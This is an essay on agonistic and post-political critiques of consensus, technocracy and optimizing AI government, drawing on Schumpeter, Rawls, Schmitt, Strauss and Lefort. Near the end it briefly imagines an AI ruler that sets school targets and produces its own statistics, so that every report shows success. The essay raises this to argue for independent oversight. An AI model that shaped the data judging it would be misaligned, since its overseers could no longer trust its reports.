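# Conflict over ends: agonistic and post-political critiques of consensus and technocratic rule, and what they imply for government by AI

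## Rule by consensus, rule by experts, and rule by an optimizing AI

In political theory, agonistic and post-political critics argue that a society cannot permanently settle its basic conflicts, whether by agreement or by handing them to experts, and that it loses something essential when it believes it has. "Agonistic" comes from the Greek *agon*, a contest. "Post-political" describes a condition in which the main parties accept one economic and institutional framework and leave the rest to management.

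Four writers supply most of the arguments. The German jurist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, thought that a world without the possibility of enmity would have no politics. The French philosophers Claude Lefort (1924–2010) and Jacques Rancière (born 1940) and the Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe (born 1943) argue as democrats that losing politics means losing democracy. The dispute is about ends, meaning what a government should aim at and for whom, rather than the means of achieving them. None of the four wrote about government by artificial intelligence, so any application of their work to it comes from later authors or by inference.

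The critics challenged three accounts of good government. In the first, democracy adds up what people already want. In the second, citizens reason their way to decisions that all can accept. In the third, those who know most decide.

### Adding up preferences

The aggregative model, which treats democracy as a procedure for adding up existing preferences, goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter of his 1942 book *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, he attacked an eighteenth-century doctrine that the people share a common good, which anyone can see by reasoning, and elect delegates to carry it out. Schumpeter denied that any such good exists. Different groups mean different things by the common good, and they disagree about ultimate values, which logic cannot settle. Some Americans wanted their country to arm and fight for what is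 right all over the globe, others wanted it to work out its own problems, and he thought a compromise would only spoil both positions. Agreeing on an end would not help much either, since people who all want health might still fight over vaccination.

Joseph Schumpeter concluded that voters choose who will decide issues rather than deciding the issues themselves. He redefined democracy as the method by which individuals gain power through a "competitive struggle for the people's vote".

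In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs formally models parties as teams that want office for its income, prestige and power. They make policy only to win votes, much as a firm makes goods to earn money. Each voter compares what he got from the incumbents with what he thinks their rivals would have given him, and votes for whichever is better. Voters' political tastes are fixed, and if everyone had perfect information, nobody could persuade anybody. When information costs something, people with the means to supply it can influence votes besides their own. Downs inferred that a rational government would then stop treating citizens with equal deference.

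In the best-known version of the model, two parties competing along a single left-right line end up with nearly the same programme, which would leave voters no choice of ends. Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, lists the assumptions behind that result, including two parties, a single round of voting and one dimension of policy. He finds that dropping almost any of them is likely to make the parties diverge to some extent.

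The criticism that this model bypasses conflict over ends is unfair to Schumpeter, who insisted on such conflict more bluntly than most of his critics. The fairer complaint is about what happens to the conflict afterwards. In Schumpeter's account, a group's demands can lie dormant for decades until a leader finds a use for them. In Downs's account, they enter as tastes that politics registers but does not form.

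### Reasoning together

Deliberative democrats hold that decisions are legitimate when they result from free and equal reasoning aimed at agreement, which they prefer to a market in votes. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1997) observed that free institutions produce many religious, philosophical and moral doctrines that nobody can reconcile. Yet citizens of the same state exercise coercive power over each other. Rawls therefore asked officials and candidates to justify their positions on constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice with reasons that they think others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. He called this the criterion of reciprocity.

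He did not expect unanimity. When argument does not settle a question, citizens vote, and the result is legitimate and binding law, though the losers may keep arguing against it. His example was Catholics who oppose a right to abortion. He was more hopeful about conflicts of class, status, ethnicity, gender and race. Once citizens accept reasonable principles of justice and believe that their institutions satisfy them, he wrote, such conflicts "need not arise, or arise so forcefully".

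In *Political Communication in Media Society*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2006) describes deliberation as a cooperative search for solutions rather than a way of adding up private preferences. The procedure gains legitimacy if it is public, everyone has an equal chance to take part, and there are good grounds to presume that its outcomes are reasonable. He leaves open, as an empirical question, whether deliberation brings people nearer the truth. Critics may object that people who disagree about ends may not share a problem to solve. Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, accordingly accuses both Habermas and John Rawls of trying to shield part of politics from the pluralism of values.

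### Leaving it to experts

Technocracy is rule justified by expert knowledge rather than by election or popular consent. An engineer who only advises a minister is not a technocrat in this sense. In *Will vs. Reason*, the political scientist Daniele Caramani (2017) treats technocracy as a rival to government by parties. In his account, the experts identify a society's goals as well as the means of reaching them. He argues that populists and technocrats both believe in a single general interest that needs no parties to work it out, but populists look for it in the will of the people and technocrats in rational inquiry. An essay in the Aspen Institute's *Populism and Technocracy in Twenty-First-Century Europe* puts this more sharply, saying that for the technocrat there is only one correct policy.

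Schumpeter gave one of the better arguments for rule from above. When Napoleon took power, France needed a religious settlement that no assembly could have reached. Anticlericals would not have conceded so much to the Church, devout Catholics would have demanded more, and peasants wanted their priests back but feared for the land they had gained in the Revolution. Napoleon imposed a concordat with the pope in 1801, and groups that could not have made these concessions voluntarily accepted it. Schumpeter inferred that government for the people sometimes works better without government by the people. His evidence is the regime's popularity, which is hard to judge under what he himself called a military dictatorship. Still, the example challenges the view that open conflict always serves people better than a competent decision from above. *Technocratic governments* (2015) also leaves open whether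 the charge that Europe's expert cabinets break with democracy has any firm basis in democratic theory or practice.

The critics' main fear about technocracy is depoliticization, which in its simplest sense means moving a contestable question into a technical, legal or expert form in which people can no longer challenge it together. How much unemployment a country should accept to hold down prices is a question about ends. When it becomes a parameter in a forecasting model, somebody has still answered it, but the answer no longer looks like a decision. The critics think the three accounts share this fault in different degrees, because each hides conflict over ends. One bypasses the conflict by counting, another dissolves it through argument, and the third hands it to experts.

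### An AI with a stated goal

In an optimizing AI government, an AI system chooses policies from a given set of options to maximize a stated objective over a given population. Like Caramani's technocracy, it is an ideal type, useful because it shows what any such government would need. Somebody must decide who counts, including whether resident foreigners, prisoners or people not yet born do, and somebody must list the options. The system also needs an objective, such as growth and equality, with a way to measure each and weights that set how much of one is worth giving up for the other. There must also be a rule about who may change any of these settings.

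Downs's government already maximizes votes, but rivals can throw it out and pursue other policies. An AI system that maximizes a fixed objective has no such rivals. Downs also saw why economists could not tell governments to maximize social welfare instead. They did not agree on what the term meant, and Kenneth Arrow had concluded that no rational method of maximizing it exists without strong restrictions on what individuals may prefer.

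*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025), by the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, objects to AI government on the same ground. It criticizes the belief that AI can produce "apolitical" answers to problems such as world hunger. Optimizing works in a factory that uses AI to detect failing machine parts from their vibrations, where little prior negotiation is needed because nobody disputes the goal or the method. Schools are harder. Everyone wants pupils to learn more, but a system that tracks their behaviour and friendships raises disputes about teaching and privacy that the shared goal does not settle, which was Schumpeter's point about health. The request for "better political decisions" is the hardest case, because people give contradictory accounts of what better means.

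To optimize anything, one must first define the goal, what counts as an improvement, and which courses of action are open. In politics people disagree about all of these, and settling them is itself a political process. Expecting an AI system to settle them therefore means expecting it to produce as output what it needs as input, which Rehak calls circular reasoning. For example, before a system could optimize for ending world hunger, people would have to decide whether it should consider cancelling debts, rewriting trade treaties or giving food away, and who would pay.

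The argument is a sound objection to the claim that optimizing stands above politics, but it does not show that optimizing requires agreement. A ruler can impose an objective, or a system can infer one from what people say and choose, and the system will still run. The dispute then shifts to whose choices were included and how the designers combined them. This holds however capable the AI is. A much stronger system might draft its own objective, but people would still have to ask why that objective should bind them.

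Rehak also doubts that an optimizing AI's decisions would settle disputes. If a system calculated that a car-free city was optimal, he expects people would immediately start arguing about how its designers had set the priorities. That is plausible where residents can inspect the settings and have somewhere to take their complaints, but where they cannot, the decision is depoliticized.

### Two policies and two regions

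Suppose a system must choose between policy A, which yields 10 units of growth and 2 of equality, and policy B, which yields 6 and 7. Let *w* be the weight on growth and 1 − *w* the weight on equality. Then A scores 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*), or 2 + 8*w*, and B scores 6*w* + 7(1 − *w*), or 7 − *w*. The scores are equal when *w* = 5/9, about 0.56. The system picks A if *w* is higher than that and B if it is lower.

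The country has two regions, North and South. People in North give growth a weight of 0.7 and people in South give it 0.3, and nobody is mistaken about what either policy will do.

| Whose weight | *w* | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.70 | 7.60 | 6.30 | A |
| South | 0.30 | 4.40 | 6.70 | B |
| Average, regions equal | 0.50 | 6.00 | 6.50 | B |
| Average, North as 70% of the population | 0.58 | 6.64 | 6.42 | A |

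Both averages look fair, since one treats the regions as equals and the other treats persons as equals. The choice of policy depends on which average the designers use, and more data about growth or equality would not help them choose. If they count persons, the average favours A only once North has about 64 per cent of the population. With North at 60 per cent, the system would choose B, although A would win a referendum between the two.

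The choice of options matters as much. A policy C with 8 units of growth and 6 of equality would score 6 + 2*w* and win under both averages, with 7.0 and 7.16. North would still prefer A, by 7.6 to 7.4, and South would still prefer B, by 6.7 to 6.6, but each would lose very little under C. This counts against Rehak's remark that AI cannot help to solve political questions, since a system that found C would have helped both regions. But it would have helped only if someone had allowed C as an option, and only if getting a little less of what one wants is an acceptable kind of loss. Schumpeter thought such losses were acceptable on questions of amount, such as spending on the unemployed, but not on questions such as whether to go to war.

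The work of each of the four theorists suggests a criticism of a different part of this machine, though these criticisms are inferences and none of the theorists made them. Schmitt would dispute its claim to neutrality, the idea that comparing 6.64 with 6.42 gives a judgment from outside the struggle between North and South. Lefort would ask who holds the power to change *w*, and whether anyone can take it away from them. Mouffe would object that setting *w* at 0.58 closes the dispute over ends, because it makes the people of South a term in an average when they could have been opponents with a programme of their own. Rancière would look at who is counted. If migrant workers live in both regions but nobody put them on the list, they have no *w*, and no change in the weights will include them.

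## Schmitt on technology as neutral ground

North and South disagree about how much growth is worth giving up for equality, but by Carl Schmitt's definition their quarrel won't become political unless they come to see each other as enemies they might one day have to fight. Schmitt set out this definition in *The Concept of the Political*, which he first published in 1927 and revised in 1932. The expanded English edition (2007) adds his 1929 lecture "The Age of Neutralizations and Depoliticizations" and Leo Strauss's 1932 commentary. In the lecture, Schmitt argued that for four centuries Europeans had kept moving to ground that looked neutral and then fighting there too, and he expected them to do the same with technology.

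### Friend and enemy

Schmitt argued that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy, as morality rests on good and evil, aesthetics on beautiful and ugly, and economics on profitable and unprofitable. He offered this as a criterion for recognizing politics, not as a full definition. An enemy is a group that confronts one's own, with a real possibility that the two will kill each other's members. The enemy need not be evil, ugly or hated, and trading with it may even be profitable. Schmitt separated the public enemy (*hostis* in Latin) from the private one (*inimicus*), and he thought the biblical command to love one's enemies applied only to private ones.

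Politics therefore has no subject matter of its own. The word describes how intense a union or separation between people has become, whatever they are quarrelling about. Schmitt used "intensity" to mean how close a conflict has come to the point where people line up on two sides and would fight, not how strongly they feel. A church becomes a political body when it wages war or can forbid its members to take part in one. A social class becomes political when Marxists treat the opposing class as an enemy to fight. Schmitt denied that war is the aim or content of politics, and he allowed that avoiding it might be sensible. But he thought that a world where war had become impossible would have no politics, though it could still have very interesting competitions and intrigues.

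Schmitt drew two conclusions that bear on government by experts. One is that no general rule or disinterested third party can settle the extreme case, because only the people involved can judge whether an opponent threatens their way of life. The other is that claiming to be neutral is itself political. He wrote that calling one's opponent "political" and oneself scientific or just is an unusually intense way of pursuing politics. After the First World War, for example, Germans argued about whether to call their payments to France "tribute" or "reparations". "Reparations" sounded more legal and less hostile, but Schmitt thought it the more political word because it added moral condemnation to the demand for money.

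Conflicts over schools, pensions and hospital budgets rarely meet Schmitt's criterion, so an AI system could administer all three for decades without facing a conflict he would call political in the full sense. The criterion alone is therefore of little use to readers interested in how a government settles ordinary disputes over ends, and the 1929 lecture is more useful to them.

### From theology to technology

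Schmitt argued that in each period Europe's leading thinkers treated one field as central and expected the answers to everything else to follow from it. In a theological age, people think all will be well once theology is in order. In a moral age they treat every problem as one of education, and in an economic age as one of producing and distributing goods. The central field also determines what shocks people. The Lisbon earthquake of 1755 set off a flood of moralizing literature, but Schmitt thought that in 1929 a similar disaster would pass almost unnoticed, while a currency collapse would grip everyone.

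| Century | Central domain | Typical intellectual |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteenth | Theology | Theologian and preacher |
| Seventeenth | Metaphysics | Scholar who builds systems |
| Eighteenth | Humanitarian morality | Enlightenment author |
| Nineteenth | Economics | Economic expert, above all Marx |
| Twentieth (provisionally) | Technology | Apparently none |

Schmitt thought the moves happened because people wanted to stop fighting. Sixteenth-century Europeans could not settle their theological disputes, so they looked for a domain where they could find a minimum of agreement. They thought they had found it in a "natural" system of religion, morality and law that did not depend on contested doctrine, and theology became a private matter. But once people relied on the new domain for answers, they brought their opposed interests into it, and the disputes sharpened until people began looking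 for neutral ground again. Schmitt called this search neutralization. By the nineteenth century it had extended to political power, and liberals described first the monarch and then the state as neutral. He thought wars had followed the same path, from religious wars to national wars with economic motives, and then to economic wars.

Technology seemed to be the neutral ground people had been searching for. A postal service delivers parcels whatever they contain, and radio carries news of every kind. Technical problems, unlike theological or moral ones, have solutions that everyone can recognize. Schmitt observed that people had come to expect peace from technical progress because all nations, classes and religions use the same devices.

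Schmitt thought technology could not be neutral ground because it has no content from which anyone could derive a decision. People had been able to draw from theology or morality an idea of progress, a type of leader and a view of how to live together, but they could not draw these from technology. The printing press had led to freedom of the press, but in 1929 a monopoly ran broadcasting and censors controlled film, so technical progress could serve freedom or oppression. And since technology serves everybody, anybody can use it as a weapon. Schmitt concluded that "every strong politics will make use of it". Its meaning for the century would become clear only when people knew which politics was strong enough to master it, and who would be friends and enemies on this new ground.

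Schmitt distinguished technology from what he called the spirit of technicity, the belief in unlimited human power over nature, including human nature. According to a commentary published by Telos Press, this spirit comes from a psychological need for reassurance that something is absolutely neutral. In the lecture, Schmitt is therefore criticizing a belief about machines, which leaves room for using them.

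Schmitt's claim that technology is not neutral, because it serves everyone, confuses two kinds of neutrality. A postal service that treats all senders alike is neutral among them, but it is not neutral ground in Schmitt's sense, because agreeing to use it settles none of their disagreements. His argument counts against expecting technology to settle disputes over ends, but not against the more modest hope that an office or a machine will treat people alike.

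### Does every neutral procedure fail?

Schmitt limited his history to Europe and to changes in what held the attention of an intellectual vanguard. He said that it was no law of human development and that he was describing neither an ascent nor a decline. He thought that several stages always exist side by side, and that Berlin was culturally closer to New York and Moscow than to Munich or Trier. These limits protect the sequence from easy counterexamples, such as a devout village in the nineteenth century. They also make it hard to test, because Schmitt gives no way to identify the vanguard except by its interest in the new domain.

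Schmitt's dates fit the history loosely. The Thirty Years' War, in which religion played a large part, lasted until 1648, well into the century he assigned to metaphysics. He names religious, national and economic wars but no war over metaphysics. He also described the first step differently in later years. Gnerre, in *Neutralization, Technology, Algorithm*, an essay that applies Schmitt to AI, quotes notes from 1945–47 in which lawyers push the theologians aside. The jurist Alberico Gentili tells the theologians to keep quiet about matters outside their remit, and in the technical age technicians tell the lawyers the same. The best-supported part of the story is the flight from theological conflict, which Schmitt considered the most consequential shift. The rest is plausible, but others could arrange it differently.

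Even if Schmitt's sequence is right, it shows at most that no field stays neutral for good. On his own account, the disputes of the sixteenth century did become private matters, which was a large gain for people who had been killing each other over them. A later conflict over something else does not mean that a peace lasting generations failed.

Unlike a field, which is a subject on which people hope to agree, a procedure such as a vote or a lottery lets them reach a decision while they still disagree. Schmitt's objection to third parties covers only the extreme case, so a court can still settle a debt between people who would never fight a war over it. He also accepted that staying neutral in other people's conflicts can be possible and reasonable. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) takes a similar middle position on AI systems, arguing that true neutrality is out of reach,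 partly because doing nothing can also favour a side, but that designers can approximate it in ways that are useful in some contexts.

A neutral procedure depends on people continuing to accept it. Schmitt's lecture gives good reason to expect that they will start to fight over who runs it when the stakes rise far enough, but no reason to expect this at once or in every dispute.

### Strauss's notes of 1932

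Leo Strauss thought that Schmitt had not gone far enough in criticizing liberalism, the tradition that puts the individual's rights before the claims of the state. Strauss's notes begin from an inconsistency in Schmitt's argument. Schmitt claims only to describe politics, and he says people cannot escape it. Pacifists strong enough to abolish war, for example, would have to wage a war against war. Yet Schmitt also writes that he does not know whether a world without enemies will ever come. If it might come, people can escape politics, and someone who objects to that prospect is defending politics rather than describing it.

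Schmitt wrote that a world without politics would still have culture, economics, morality, law, art and entertainment. Strauss thought entertainment was the most important item on this list, and concluded that Schmitt defended the political because he feared a world of amusement in which nothing was serious enough to die for. On this reading, the defence was a moral judgment, which Schmitt tried to hide because he had dismissed moral judgments about politics as private opinions.

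Strauss also offered a better argument for the lecture's thesis than Schmitt did. People can in principle always agree on the means to a fixed end, he wrote, but they always quarrel about the ends themselves. Anyone who wants agreement at all costs must therefore stop asking what is right and talk only about means, which is how the search for neutral ground led to technology. Strauss thought that such agreement sacrifices the meaning of human life. His argument does not depend on Schmitt's sequence of centuries, and it explains why a government that optimizes a given objective can look so peaceful. But it applies only where people want agreement "at all costs", because people who vote on an end and keep arguing about it have not stopped asking what is right.

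Strauss's last objection is that Schmitt's alternative to neutrality, valuing the political as such, requires respecting everyone who is ready to fight, whatever they are fighting for. Schmitt therefore tolerates all serious convictions as long as their holders are prepared for war, much as the liberal tolerates all honest ones as long as their holders keep the peace. Strauss called this "a liberalism with the opposite polarity". Schmitt's theory favors no particular end, although he had complained that technology is indifferent to ends.

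*From Legitimacy to Dictatorship—and Back Again*, a study of Strauss and Schmitt, reports that Stephen Holmes reads Strauss's notes as a call for an anti-liberalism more extreme than Schmitt's, but it disputes that reading.

### Schmitt's Nazism and the uses of his diagnosis

Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in May 1933. Tracy Strong, who wrote the foreword to the English edition, notes that Schmitt published several works defending the regime's policies, some of them anti-Semitic. In 1936 an SS newspaper attacked him, but Hermann Göring protected him and he kept his post at the University of Berlin. After the war the Allies detained him for eighteen months but never formally charged him. According to a 2005 article in The American Interest, the French philosopher Yves Charles Zarka republished Schmitt's defence of the Nuremberg race laws in Paris to lower his standing among his admirers on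 the left. Some of those admirers call such writings regrettable opportunism, which the article treats as a poor excuse.

One way to defend Schmitt's diagnosis is to point out that he wrote his most influential works under the Weimar Republic, before he joined the Nazi Party, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* notes. But his preference for a ruler who decides also predates 1933. In *Political Theology* (1922), he defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, the moment when the normal rules no longer apply. He later urged President Hindenburg to use the constitution's emergency powers, which Strong presents as an attempt to defend the republic against the extremes of left and right.

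Other writers use Schmitt's ideas while stating which of his views they reject. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on digital power, draws on his account of the exception but adds, "Schmitt admires the exception; this essay does not." It cites the historian Timothy Snyder, who uses the same idea to mark the point where the rule of law gives way to authoritarianism. Mouffe, who edited *The Challenge of Carl Schmitt* (1999), keeps his view that enmity is always possible but wants institutions that turn enemies into adversaries.

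Guilhot (2020), in *Automatic Leviathan*, doubts that Schmitt can help people who want to resist rule by algorithms. He warns that calls to restore political decision often drift into a "reactionary longing for a deus ex machina". Schmitt's decisionism holds that political order rests on a decision rather than a norm. Following the philosopher Karl Löwith, Guilhot argues that this doctrine is as neutral about content as technology is. This objection is close to Strauss's last one and is hard to answer on Schmitt's behalf.

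A democrat can adopt some parts of Schmitt's theory more easily than others. Anyone can test his claim that people flee to neutral ground and then fight over it, and a democrat can accept the result without wanting a sovereign. The claim that somebody must decide does not imply that one person must, since parliaments and electorates also decide things. The friend–enemy criterion is harder to adopt, because it makes readiness to kill the defining feature of real politics. The end of the lecture has the same bias. Schmitt asks which politics will be strong enough to master technology, and a democrat would also ask to whom that politics would be accountable.

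### AI as the next neutral ground

Gnerre sees two dangers in presenting a technology as neutral. The first is that somebody exploits the claim. Gnerre reads Schmitt as teaching that every claim to neutrality conceals a vested interest. That is too strong, because such a claim can be an honest mistake, but it is a good reason to ask who benefits. The second danger is that nobody decides any more. In his writing on Hobbes, Schmitt remarked that it would be absurd to call a traffic light's changes "decisions", since the mechanism follows its own logic. Gnerre asks what happens when machines can simulate a decision.

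*The Chancellor Trap (2026)* warns that an official may keep the formal right to command while an AI system gradually takes over the capacity to carry out commands and to shape what they mean. Schmitt's sovereign had to recognize that a situation was exceptional. A system that handles unusual cases by statistical probability treats exceptions as outliers, and the official gradually loses the ability to notice them. This worry applies even without a dictator. If a flood destroys a region, a model may well detect that the data look strange, but somebody still has to judge whether to suspend the spending rules. A parliament can do that if its members can see that the question has arisen.

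Guilhot gives a reason to doubt that such systems remove the sovereign. Cybernetics, the postwar science of self-regulating systems, produced machines that resemble governments in that they dampen internal conflict, respond to outside events, and seem to generate decisions. He argues that in the 1960s and 1970s these techniques helped protect political leadership from the mass of social demands on the state. Schmitt missed this because he kept treating technology and politics as opposed. On Guilhot's account, an AI administrator might strengthen the people in charge while making them harder to see.

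Schmitt's mechanism can also be applied to North and South, though this is an inference and none of these authors makes it. The regions might accept an AI administrator because neither trusts the other's ministers, then find that a weight on growth of 0.50 gives one policy and a weight of 0.58 gives the other. Each region would then have a reason to fight for control of the weight, the list of options and the people who maintain the system. Unlike the radio of 1929, which has no criterion for judging what it broadcasts, an optimizing system needs a criterion to run. Schmitt's reason for denying that technology is neutral therefore fits AI badly, but his conclusion is easier to reach, because the regions can fight over the criterion itself. The question his book raises about a technical organization spanning the world also applies to AI. People would have to ask who held its "frightening power",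 he wrote, and it would be no answer to say that things would administer themselves.

The rivalry over AI partly tests Schmitt's prediction that people will fight over the technology they turned to as neutral ground. *Sovereign AI* (2025), which cites his definition of sovereignty, discusses how states must choose which components of AI to control and which dependencies to accept. It asks whether a country is still sovereign over a system that it builds at home but trains on data reflecting other countries' values. FEPS (2026), a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, warns of an "AI dictatorship" that would require only an alliance of very rich companies with very powerful states, not superintelligence. Both fit Schmitt's view that any strong politics can use technology as a weapon. They are weaker evidence that people first turn to technology because they think it neutral. States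 also compete for oil, which nobody considered neutral, so a race for a source of power does not show that people first sought peace through it. Firms that compete for customers are also not enemies in his sense. Better evidence would be a case in which two sides handed a dispute to an AI system because both thought it impartial, and then fought over who controlled it.

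## Lefort's empty place of power, and an AI that might fill it

Schmitt expected people who turned to technology for peace to end up fighting over who controlled it. Claude Lefort asked how a society can let its members fight over power without any of them winning it for good. He answered that in a democracy the place of power is empty. The phrase makes sense only in contrast to the regimes he compared democracy with. Taken alone, it can sound plainly false, since every democracy has a government.

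Lefort came to the subject through his criticism of the Soviet Union. *From the Critique of Totalitarianism to the Invention of Democracy*, an essay on his career, begins with the Trotskyist resistance group he joined in occupied Paris. In 1948 he and Cornelius Castoriadis founded Socialisme ou Barbarie, a group that saw Soviet society as divided between people who gave orders and people who carried them out. Trotsky had called the Soviet bureaucracy a parasite on a socialist economy, but Lefort's group thought it was a new ruling class. After Hungarian workers rose against that class in 1956, Lefort gradually gave up the idea that any revolution could end social division, and he began to ask what the Soviet system had suppressed.

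Lefort gave his answer in "The Image of the Body and Totalitarianism" (1979), which appears in *The Political Forms of Modern Society* (1986), and "The Question of Democracy" (1983), which opens *Democracy and Political Theory* (1988). In the second essay he criticizes political scientists for treating politics as one sector of society, next to the economy and the law. In his view a regime is a "form of society", which includes a shared way of telling just from unjust and true from false, and a way for the society to picture itself.

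### The king's two bodies

Lefort's picture of monarchy resembles the one in the historian Ernst Kantorowicz's *The King's Two Bodies* (1957). English lawyers had held that the king had a natural body, which could fall ill and die, and a "body politic" that nobody could see or touch and that never aged. This doctrine explained how sovereignty could pass from one king to the next without a gap. *The Fate of the Body Politic* (Neocleous, 2001) points out that the doctrine renewed a much older comparison between a realm and a human body. In the twelfth century John of Salisbury had made the prince the head, the judges the eyes and ears, and the peasants the feet.

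According to Lefort, the king linked the human world to something above it, at first God and later a sovereign Justice and Reason. He was both above the laws and subject to law, so his power was limited, and Lefort refuses to call the regime despotic. Because the king embodied the realm, the realm seemed to be a single body. Its ranks appeared to rest on an unconditional foundation, so a peasant might hate his lord without wondering why there were lords. People also had an unspoken sense of what they were to one another.

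### What democracy took away

On Lefort's account, after the French revolutionaries beheaded Louis XVI in 1793, no person or group could embody power as the king had. Those who govern a democracy win power in a contest with permanent rules, hold it for a time and then have to compete for it again. People can see only the machinery of government and the "mere mortals" who run it. Lefort also warns against concluding that power has simply moved into the people.

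The king had also united power with law and knowledge, and democracy separates them. A party that wins an election on a promise to cut unemployment gains the right to set employment policy, but winning does not make its decrees lawful or its unemployment figures correct. Judges and statisticians work by their own standards, which people also continue to argue about.

Lefort adds that when a society lets parties compete openly for office, it accepts that it is divided and so makes other conflicts legitimate too. Strikers and religious dissenters can oppose the government and still belong to the country.

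Lefort calls this change "the dissolution of the markers of certainty". Marchart (2000), in *Division and Democracy*, complains that readers have turned the phrase into a slogan about how uncertain modern life is. Lefort meant that nobody can appeal to God, nature or history to settle for good who should rule or what is just. A democrat can be entirely sure that slavery is wrong, but being right about it does not entitle her to govern.

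### The people as a count

In "The Question of Democracy," Lefort says that the people becomes least real on election day, when it is supposed to express its will. Voting separates each citizen from family, trade and parish and turns him into a unit in a total, so that "Number replaces substance." A landlord and his tenant count equally. The result is a division, perhaps 52 to 48, which may be different next time. Lefort notes that socialists as well as conservatives resisted universal suffrage in the nineteenth century, and he thinks they disliked the idea of a society that nobody could represent as a whole.

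Late in life he qualified the remark in an interview with the historian Pierre Rosanvallon, which La Vie des idées published in English in 2013. He said that voting does more than count individuals, because their opinions also carry the views of unions, parties, associations and neighbourhoods, which suddenly become visible on election day.

An optimizing AI and an election both turn people into numbers, but the election shows how they are divided. With North at 70 per cent of the population, the AI averages the two regions' weights on growth to 0.58, a figure that nobody in either region holds. A vote between policies A and B would split 70 to 30, and the losers would know how many they were and how many people they still had to win over. The average hides this and presents the country as if it had one preference. Publishing the full spread of weights would remove part of the difference,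 but the 30 per cent would also need an occasion on which winning people over could change the result.

### The people as one

Lefort describes totalitarianism as an attempt to undo this under modern conditions. A party claims to differ in kind from other parties, to speak for the whole people and to stand above the law. Power, law and knowledge fuse again, and the rulers claim to know the ultimate goals of society. In Lefort's account, totalitarianism identifies the people with the proletariat, the proletariat with the party, the party with its leadership, and finally the leadership with one man, whom he calls the Egocrat, a word he took from Alexander Solzhenitsyn. The resulting society, the "People-as-One", admits no internal division.

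Marchart explains that a king had something above him by which others could judge him, whereas the Egocrat has one body and nothing beyond it. The People-as-One also needs enemies, because real divisions persist and the regime has to blame them on outsiders, such as spies, saboteurs or rich peasants. The regime pictures society as a body, which must expel its parasites, and as a machine, which its engineers constantly rebuild to produce a "new man".

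Lefort says that when power is fused with knowledge, experience can never challenge the ruling theory. The essay on his career gives the example of the Five-Year Plan, whose proclaimed results had little to do with how people lived.

Lefort suggests that a democracy is in danger of becoming totalitarian when war or economic crisis makes people insecure and class conflict grows too sharp for parties and parliaments to handle. Power then appears to be "no more than an instrument" of private interests and ambition, and people may start to long for a ruler who embodies them all. *Modernity Gone Awry*, a study of Lefort, concludes that democracy always risks degenerating into totalitarianism.

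The account fits Germany in 1933 better than it fits Russia, which was Lefort's main case. Rosanvallon remarked in the interview that Soviet society had never known equal conditions, and Russia had no settled democracy to lose in 1917. Marchart avoids this difficulty by deriving totalitarianism from the democratic revolution in general, which changed what any later ruler could claim. That may be right, but it is much harder to test.

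### Is the place really empty?

Parties, rich donors and senior officials hold great power in every democracy, some for decades. Lefort knew this, and wrote that minorities have constantly used democratic institutions to keep power, knowledge and rights for themselves, and that state bureaucracies had grown as Tocqueville foresaw. In the interview he distinguished real power, which a majority may well hand to a government, from a symbolic dimension of power that no government can make its own. Tomaž Mastnak, another reader of Lefort, adds that the people do not possess power either, though they exercise it when they vote.

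Japan's Liberal Democratic Party illustrates the difference. It has occupied the place of power almost without a break since 1955, yet it gave up office after the elections of 1993 and 2009. A new president can do more damage to the emptiness of that place by announcing that whoever opposes him opposes the nation.

The symbolic claim therefore has observable consequences. When a government loses an election and refuses to go, judges, soldiers and civil servants either treat it as a usurper or keep obeying. Lefort is less helpful about a slower threat, in which the same donors get their way under every government. The place of power is then still symbolically empty, but the contest for it decides less and less. He gives no threshold at which this becomes fatal, though his list of danger signs implies one, since it includes the moment when people come to see power as a mere tool of private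 interests.

Neocleous objects on historical grounds, arguing that the revolutionaries moved the body politic from the king to the people. Rousseau wrote of the "social body", the Abbé Sieyès wanted to make all citizens into one, and the Declaration of 1793 stated that oppressing a single member oppressed the whole. On this reading, fascism radicalized a democratic image. Rancière makes a related complaint, that the people had a double body before any king lost his double body. The interview offers Neocleous some support. Rosanvallon observes there that some French villages voted almost unanimously until the end of the Second Empire in 1870, and treated a dissenting vote as an attack on the community. Rosanvallon also says that politicians have rarely accepted Lefort's definition of democracy, and Lefort replies that accepting it isn't in their interest.

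This evidence counts against reading Lefort as a historian of what democrats believed, but it does less to undermine his account of what their institutions do. A revolutionary could believe that the people was one body and still set up elections that showed, every few years, that it was divided.

### Office, knowledge and ownership

Lefort died in 2010, and none of the readers named above applies his work to AI, so what follows is inference. His theory suggests three ways an AI ruler might fill the place of power.

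An AI might hold office without a term, and it need not give opponents the opening that a dictator's death does. But democracies already have some offices with no fixed term. American federal judges can serve for life, and most civil servants stay on when governments change. Lefort's argument concerns the place from which a society is governed as a whole, so an AI that sorts tax returns is no more of a threat than a permanent tax inspector. An optimizing AI government is different because the system chooses the policies. Giving it a term would not be enough to keep the place of power empty, since Lefort counts elections that give one party 99 per cent of the vote among the marks of Soviet rule. A vote every five years on whether to keep the AI would be a similar formality if no rival programme stood against it.

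The most serious of the three worries is that the AI might also join power to knowledge. Lefort's concern is with rulers who claim to know what society is for. A government can consult a system that accurately forecasts the effects of policies without becoming totalitarian, because those forecasts concern means. But an AI ruler would come close to what Lefort feared if people took its skill at prediction as proof that its objective was right. Someone who objected to the weight that objective gave to growth would then seem misinformed, when she actually disagreed about ends.

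The theory that experience can't challenge also has a modern form. Suppose one system sets the target for school results, runs the schools and produces the test statistics. If pupils learn to pass the tests and little else, every report will show success. An AI need not behave like a party ideologue, because it can revise its forecasts when the data contradict them, but only if it did not shape those data itself. The obvious safeguard is a statistics office that answers to somebody else.

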